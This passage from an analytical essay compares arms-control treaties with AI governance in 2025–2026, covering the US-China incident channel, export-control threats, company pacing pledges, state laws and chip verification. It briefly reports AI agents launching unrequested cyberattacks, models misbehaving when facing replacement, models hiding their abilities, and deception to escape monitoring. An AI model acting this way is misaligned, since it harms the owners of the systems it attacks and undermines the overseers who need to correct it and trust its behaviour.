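*(Just Like) New START is Over* (Lewis and Stein, 2026) mentioned a reported handshake deal to do nothing drastic for six months while the United States and Russia talked. After the six months, Kommersant's *Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего* (2026) reported that there was no dialogue. Russia had offered to keep to the old limits, but Washington wanted a better agreement that included China. In September the Kremlin's spokesman said talks should have started "yesterday" (DeCamp, 2026, *Kremlin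 Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started 'Yesterday'*).

China has little reason to join the United States and Russia in limiting nuclear weapons. It has more than 600 warheads, while the other two are each believed to have more than 5,000, according to AP's *Trump, Xi and Putin hold rare 3-way talks on nuclear risks* (2026). Equal limits near China's level would require the two larger powers to dismantle most of their weapons, while a freeze at present numbers would leave China far behind.

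The leaders of the United States, China and Russia met in Shenzhen in November 2026. They repeated that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought", but did not agree on reductions or a timetable for negotiations (Lotz, *Trump, Putin and Xi end historic nuclear summit with no major deal*, 2026). President Putin said their declaration would not force countries to comply (Reuters, *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit*, 2026).

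The end of New START does not by itself make a first strike advantageous. Both countries have missile submarines at sea, and a few hundred extra warheads would not help an attacker find them. The greater loss is the inspections and data exchanges. Without them, each side has to plan for the largest force the other might have, which could make deterrence more expensive. In Powell's model, a high enough cost of deterrence can become a reason for war.

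### How agreements ended

Most of the major arms agreements ended when a government openly left or suspended them.

| Agreement | Main means of checking | In force | What ended it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Washington Naval Treaty | Spies and newspapers | 1923–1936 | Japan gave notice and left |
| Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty | Satellites | 1972–2002 | The United States withdrew |
| INF Treaty | Satellites and inspectors | 1988–2019 | The United States withdrew, accusing Russia of building a banned missile |
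| Conventional Armed Forces in Europe Treaty | Inspectors | 1992–2023 | Russia withdrew and NATO members suspended it |
| New START | Satellites and inspectors | 2011–2026 | Russia suspended its participation, and the treaty later expired |
| Iran nuclear deal | Inspectors | 2016–2018 | The United States withdrew, and Iran later exceeded the limits |
| India-Pakistan agreement | Lists only | Since 1991 | Still in force |

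Of the agreements that ended, only the INF Treaty ended mainly over an accusation of secret cheating, which Russia denied. Detecting a violation did not always lead to a quick remedy. In 1983 American satellites spotted a large Soviet radar near Krasnoyarsk that violated the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, but the Soviet government did not admit the violation until 1989. Critics of arms control argue that governments are slow to act on such evidence because they want to protect the treaty.

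An agreement's long survival is also weak evidence that it changed anyone's behaviour. George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom argued in *Is the Good News About Compliance Good News About Cooperation?* (1996) that states comply with most treaties because most treaties require little more than the states would have done anyway. The India-Pakistan agreement fits that description fairly well. The naval treaty is better evidence of changed behaviour, because the powers scrapped ships and cancelled others already under construction. Even so, they spent some of the savings on cruisers and other weapons that the treaty did not limit.

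The more durable agreements had three things in common. Each side could let the other check its compliance without revealing many other secrets. A small violation would not have won a war, and both sides could still defend themselves or retaliate if the agreement failed. Iran had much less protection of this last kind, and its agreement was the shortest-lived in the table.

How quickly a state could gain an advantage by leaving an agreement also mattered. Japan had to give two years' notice before it left the naval treaty, and a new battleship then took several years to build, so its rivals had time to respond. By 2025 American intelligence estimated that Iran could probably produce enough enriched uranium for one bomb in less than a week, although building the bomb would have taken longer. A limit on AI that left a state without large data centres would give its rivals years of warning,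 but a state that kept its chips and only promised not to train AI on them could resume training within days.

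## AI agreements, pledges and laws in 2025 and 2026

The AI arrangements of 2025 and 2026 require much less than the arms treaties did. The United States and China have agreed to talk and to tell each other about incidents, but not to limit how fast either develops AI. Leading AI companies have made safety pledges, and three American states have passed laws covering the largest developers. Whether any of this reduces the incentive to rush or attack depends on whom it binds, what counts as a breach, who would notice one and what the consequences would be.

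| Arrangement | Whom it binds | What counts as a breach | Who would notice | Cost of a breach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US-China incident channel, September 2026 | Two governments | Undefined | The other government, if it detects the incident itself | None specified |
| White House accord, September 2026 | Six companies | Failing to set up the promised controls and audits | Outside evaluators and company boards | Loss of reputation |
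| Anthropic's embedded evaluators, September 2026 | Anthropic | Refusing the evaluators access | The evaluators | Loss of reputation |
| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | Developers of the largest models | Breaking the company's own published safety rules, or not reporting a serious incident | State officials and whistleblowers | Up to $1 million per violation |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Large developers with revenue above $500 million | Publishing no safety rules, or reporting a serious incident late | State officials | Up to $1 million for a first violation |

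### A hotline for AI incidents

Presidents Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met in Washington in September 2026. According to the White House, they agreed to hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", named after Trump's preferred term for AI, and to open a channel for AI incidents. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, pointed out that nobody had explained which incidents would be serious enough to report, or what each side would have to tell the other. The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) reports that the agenda also included shipping tolls, North Korea and Iran's nuclear programme.

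American and Chinese officials held their first talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. That November, Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans should keep control of any decision to use nuclear weapons. In May 2026, President Trump said that he and Xi had "talked about possibly working together for guardrails", according to *President Trump's AI Leadership is winning support*, an article for the America First Policy Institute (Salvador, 2026).

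In *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*, Lonergan (2026) quotes a more general Chinese account of the September meeting, which said that the two countries could continue their dialogue and that "AI must be kept under human control". Lonergan classes the new channel and dialogue as confidence-building measures, voluntary steps that make rivals more transparent to each other and so reduce the risk of accidental escalation. The Cold War hotline had the same purpose. Lonergan argues that these measures are not arms control, since they do not slow either country's AI work or change the balance between them, and they include no verification or enforcement.

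An AI accident could easily look like an attack. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), an essay by Anthropic's head, Dario Amodei, describes an incident in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents carried out cyberattacks that nobody had asked for. If such a swarm broke into a Chinese power company, officials in Beijing would have to decide whether an escaped model or the US government was responsible.

Suppose the other side thinks there is a 40 percent chance that the attack was deliberate. It expects Washington to report a real accident 90 percent of the time, but also to claim an accident in 60 percent of deliberate attacks, as cover. A message claiming an accident would lower its estimate only from 40 to 31 percent. If Washington also had to send the developer's records, and could fake convincing ones in only 10 percent of deliberate attacks, the two together would lower it to 7 percent. The channel's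 value therefore depends mostly on what the two sides have agreed to send.

Silence also becomes more alarming once a channel exists. With the same figures and no duty to send records, hearing nothing raises the suspicion of an attack from 40 to 73 percent. The missing definition of an incident therefore matters, because a government that did not report an escape because it thought it too minor could look like an attacker.

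Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. They agreed to set up "minimum guardrails" for AI safety and discussed superintelligence without defining the term, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). On the same day, Trump spoke against global rules that could constrain AI, while Xi called for the two countries to coordinate on safety, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). Such guardrails can serve as a focal point only if both governments know what limits they set.

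### Threatening to slow China down

BigGo Finance reported that the United States tightened its limits on exports of advanced AI chips to China just before the Shenzhen meeting. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) listed chips and export controls among the disputes the two leaders left unresolved. Some American writers see these controls as a way to keep China behind, while others would use the threat of such measures to get an agreement.

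In *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, Salib and Goldstein (2026) assume that China will not accept a pacing agreement that leaves it permanently in second place. They conclude that the United States must be prepared to threaten "throttling" to get a mutual deal. Most obviously, it could throttle the supply of chips and chipmaking machines.

Suppose, hypothetically, that China values an unrestricted race at 40, a race in which it is short of chips at 25, and a pacing agreement that keeps it second at 30. It would refuse the agreement if it expected no throttling of its chip supply, but accept if it thought the United States was more than two-thirds likely to throttle after a refusal. China would accept an agreement worth 45 without any threat, but the United States would probably have to give up some of its lead to offer one. The earlier Lawfare proposal that both countries should reach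 transformative AI at about the same time is close to such an agreement.

China must also believe that signing would prevent throttling. If it expected throttling either way, and an agreement under throttling were worth only 20, it would have no reason to sign. Even if refusing were certain to bring throttling, China would sign only if it thought throttling after signing was less than 50 percent likely. Tightening export limits just before agreeing on guardrails does not encourage that belief. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) does not encourage it either, because it proposes seeking coordination with China on safety while "holding the line on export controls". Controls that stay in place whatever China does may slow its progress, but they give it no reason to sign an agreement.

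China can also restrict trade. In October 2025 it announced sweeping controls on exports of rare earths, which American manufacturers need, and Trump threatened an extra tariff of 100 percent. Within weeks the two governments agreed to a truce and suspended the measures. Economic threats can evidently get both sides to negotiate, but this truce restored trade without limiting either country's AI.

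The threat to restrict chip sales also weakens each time the United States carries it out, because Chinese companies that cannot buy American chips have more reason to buy Chinese ones. If China has its own supply, it has little to fear from further restrictions. Until then, restricting sales could give China a reason to act early, as the American oil embargo of 1941 did for Japan.

The best argument for throttling is that it could help enforce an agreement. The United States could impose it gradually and reverse it, so it could punish a breach without starting a war, which would be hard to do with missiles. If cheating on a pacing agreement would gain China 12 units of benefit and renewed throttling would take away 15, China would keep the agreement as long as the chance of discovery was above 80 percent. That chance would be hard to achieve because AI is hard to inspect. China would also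 need a way to punish American cheating, because a mutual agreement has to restrain the side that is ahead.

### What the companies promised

In June 2026 Amodei wrote that earlier policy measures were "not enough", citing Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model that had shown how seriously frontier AI could threaten cybersecurity. By September he was calling on the industry to slow down. AI systems had begun to speed up the building of their own successors, and the attacks by OpenAI's agents suggested what a more capable swarm might do. Amodei thought that within six to twelve months such a swarm might be able to take over computers across the whole internet. He thought an extra year or two before models became critically capable could greatly reduce the danger.

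Pacing as Amodei defines it doesn't stop training. Companies would take enough time to make their models safe, and outside evaluators would confirm that they had. The plan has three steps, with different conditions attached:

- Each frontier company gives a team of outside evaluators the same kind of continuing access that employees have. Anthropic committed itself to this step without waiting for anyone else.
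- Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. This needs the whole industry, and for some forms of coordination the government's help as well, presumably because competitors who agree to hold back products risk breaking competition law.
- Democratic governments try to reach an understanding with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify it.

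In September, Anthropic committed to being monitored, but a limit on the speed of its AI development depended on others. Gibson (2026), in *AI leaders join call for a slowdown in new developments*, reported that the heads of several rival companies backed the idea of a limit within days. They included Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk, whose companies include xAI. This support commits a company to little until someone specifies a speed and a date.

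Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees that a commercial race can make AI more dangerous but objects to letting the industry police itself. Karpf notes that when Anthropic's chief executive proposed slowing the race, the company was winning it and preparing to sell shares to the public. How much a slowdown would favour the leader depends on its design. The leader stays ahead if every company may improve at the same rate, but the others can catch up if no company may pass a given level of capability until evaluators approve. Companies that are behind should find the second design much easier to accept, as should China.

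Competition had already led developers to weaken earlier pledges. When OpenAI revised its *Preparedness Framework* in April 2025, it reserved the right to adjust its safety requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It said it would first confirm that the risks had changed and would announce any adjustment publicly. In February 2026 Anthropic removed from its Responsible Scaling Policy a 2023 promise to pause training whenever its safety measures fell behind. Anthropic argued that if one developer paused while less careful ones carried on, the world might end up less safe. This is the reasoning in Tan's model, where a developer that trusts itself more than its rivals has an additional reason to go first.

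A promise to admit evaluators is easier to keep than a promise to slow down, because it does not require a company to fall behind. It also addresses a weakness of voluntary pacing in Fudenberg and Koh's model, where firms cannot see each other's unreleased systems. Amodei reported in November that Anthropic had begun working with embedded evaluators. But evaluators can help sustain restraint among rivals only if the rivals also admit them and can learn from the findings.

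Amodei compares the evaluators to the supervisors that governments place inside large banks. Unlike the evaluators, bank supervisors work for an authority that can fine the bank or restrict its business. Even those powers may not be enough. When Silicon Valley Bank collapsed in March 2023, the Federal Reserve had 31 open supervisory findings against it, about three times as many as for similar banks. The supervisors had noticed many of the problems but had not made the bank fix them in time.

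On 29 September OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and the chip designer Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that the one-page document calls for "four layers of controls and auditing", including outside evaluators and independent oversight by company boards. Trump called it "morally binding". It mentions possible future laws, but *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord* (Kanchwala, 2026) notes that it creates no legally binding rules. Trump's adviser David Sacks presented it as companies accepting responsibility, while Amodei called it only "a start".

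The accord at least covers several direct competitors at once, so none of them has to accept auditors alone. But it has no penalty, and it leaves it to the companies to act on most of what the auditors find. According to Basu, the *New York Times* reported on the day of the signing that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. If so, OpenAI failed mainly by not acting on problems it already knew about.

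Amodei relies on reputation for some of the enforcement. New employees who chose Anthropic because of a responsible practice are asked to say so to the companies they turned down. After a few have done this, those companies usually become much more interested in the practice. This resembles the mechanism Greif attributed to the Maghribi traders, except that it involves engineers instead of merchants. It should work best for practices that outsiders can see and that take little time. Amodei admits that a company sets a more powerful example when it leads, and that leading also speeds up the whole field.

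By November Amodei also wanted laws. The proposed legislation would require risk assessments, testing, audits and embedded evaluators. It would also set speed limits to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement, and would control the pace of frontier development more generally. Computing power may be the wrong unit for a speed limit, even though it is the easiest to measure. On 4 December Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that better algorithms had contributed more than anything else to recent gains in capability. Most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, so a cap on computing power above that level would not have slowed them.

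The alternative is to limit what models can do. But a developer learns what a model can do only after at least partly training it, and capable models may hide their abilities, as Mohseni warned.

In November 2025 Anthropic promised to preserve, for at least as long as the company exists, the weights of every model it had publicly released. It gave safety as one reason, because some Claude models had misbehaved in tests when they faced replacement. A model that expects to be stored instead of deleted has less to lose by accepting a shutdown, so the promise changes the payoffs in Salib and Goldstein's game between humans and AI systems, though a stored model still cannot pursue its goals. No model could sue if Anthropic broke the promise. Idaho and Utah have moved away from private law rights for AI by passing laws, in 2022 and 2024 respectively, that deny AI systems legal personhood.

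### Three state laws

California's SB 53 turns some voluntary promises into legal duties. Developers that train the largest models and have annual revenue above $500 million must publish a safety framework and follow it. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation, including a false statement about compliance. A company may still weaken its framework, but it must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days, so changes like those OpenAI and Anthropic made to their policies have to be public.

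The company writes the rules that the state enforces, so a developer that promises less has less to violate. The fine is also small compared with the value of being first. In the simplified version of Tan's model, a developer stopped rushing once it was sure to face a penalty of just over 15 percent of the prize. If releasing first were worth $1 billion, that penalty would be just over $150 million, more than 150 times the maximum fine for one violation. The European Union's AI Act comes closer, setting the maximum fine for makers of general-purpose models at 15 million euros or 3 percent of worldwide revenue, whichever is higher. For a company with revenue of $50 billion, 3 percent is $1.5 billion.

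SB 53 does more to make developers' conduct visible. Large developers must regularly send California's emergency services office a summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk from models they use internally. The law also protects employees who report serious dangers. Rivals cannot see the internal models or read the summaries, and the office will publish only anonymised annual reports on incidents. A developer trying to judge whether its competitors are showing restraint will learn more from their published frameworks than from the information the state collects.

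The law's definitions also leave gaps. Developers must report a critical safety incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Such incidents include loss of control that causes death or injury, and a model deceiving its developer to escape monitoring in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. The attacks by OpenAI's agents hurt nobody and did little economic damage, so the duty to report a similar incident might depend on how lawyers read the clause on deception. The law applies only to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, including later fine-tuning. If Kaplan's figures count operations in the same way, most of the Claude models of 2026 fall below this threshold.

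The 15-day reporting deadline could also delay a warning over the hotline, because Washington cannot warn Beijing about an escape it has not heard of. New York's RAISE Act will shorten the deadline to 72 hours for the companies it covers, but they will report to state officials, who would still have to pass the reports on to Washington.

The AI bill that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 allowed fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Negotiations with Governor Kathy Hochul reduced those limits to $1 million and $3 million before the law took effect. In July 2026, Illinois Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315. It is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). An auditor can check whether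 a company follows its own framework, whereas California has to rely on the company or a whistleblower for that information.

None of these state laws can reassure a developer about a foreign rival that does no business in the state. Their future is also uncertain. In December 2025 Trump ordered the Justice Department to create a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. Developers will be slower to invest in compliance if they expect a judge or Congress to remove the requirement.

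### What inspectors could check

A pacing agreement between the United States and China would need checks that neither government controlled. The most detailed proposal is Scher, Abecassis and colleagues' *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. It would halt dangerous advances but let people keep using today's safe applications. It would ban training runs above 10^24 operations and require owners to keep any cluster more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100 chips in a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s running at a realistic speed would take about five years to reach that limit, so unmonitored clusters could not easily be used to break it.

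Large data centres are already hard to hide. A training run of 10^26 operations that lasted 100 days would use roughly 29,000 H100s and draw about 40 megawatts, as much as some 30,000 American homes. Satellites can spot the cooling equipment and power lines such a site needs. They can't show what the chips are doing, because a building used to train a forbidden model looks the same as one used to answer customers' questions.

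Tracking the chips themselves is partly possible. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a chip that answers a trusted server within 10 milliseconds must be less than 1,000 kilometres away. A chip can delay its answer to seem farther away, but it cannot seem closer than it is. Reuters reported in December 2025 that Nvidia had built location software of this kind, which customers could choose to install. However, millions of chips are already in use without this check, and a hostile owner could disconnect a chip.

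*Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority*, a 2025 report from the Center for a New American Security, estimated that smugglers took between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024 despite American export controls. The width of that range shows how little outsiders know. A treaty would have the advantage that both governments had agreed to the count, but each would start out unsure how many chips the other had left off its list.

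Checks on what chips compute are further from practical use. Yonadav Shavit proposed one method in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023). Each chip would occasionally save a snapshot of the model weights it was working on, and the developer would keep records of every large training run. Inspectors would pick chips at random and test whether their snapshots matched the records. If 1 percent of the chips had taken part in a secret run, a random sample of 300 would include at least one of them 95 percent of the time. The method fails if the secret run uses chips that are not on the inspectors' list.

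Changes in how companies build AI make these checks harder. Developers increasingly train models by having them attempt tasks and rewarding success, and much of that work looks like ordinary use to an inspector. Better algorithms also make any fixed limit on computing power less effective. If the computing power needed for a given ability fell sixfold each year, then within about two and a half years a developer could do with 10^24 operations what takes 10^26 today. The parties would have to keep lowering the limit, and each reduction would require a new negotiation between rivals whose relative strength had changed.

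Inspection could also expose targets, as Coe and Vaynman found with weapons. Disclosing the locations of the largest data centres would add little to what an attacker can learn from satellites. A complete register of smaller clusters would be more dangerous, because it would include the spare capacity that a country following the Rideout strategy would need to recover from an attack. An inspector inside a data centre might also see weaknesses in its power and cooling, or find a way to steal the model.

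Engineers can limit what inspectors learn about the models. A developer could give inspectors a cryptographic fingerprint of its training records, a short code that changes if anyone alters the records. Inspectors could later request a few records at random and check them against the fingerprint without seeing the rest. No comparable method hides the location of the buildings that house the chips. An inspector can confirm that a site holds 5,000 chips without learning what the owner uses them for, but has to know where the site is.
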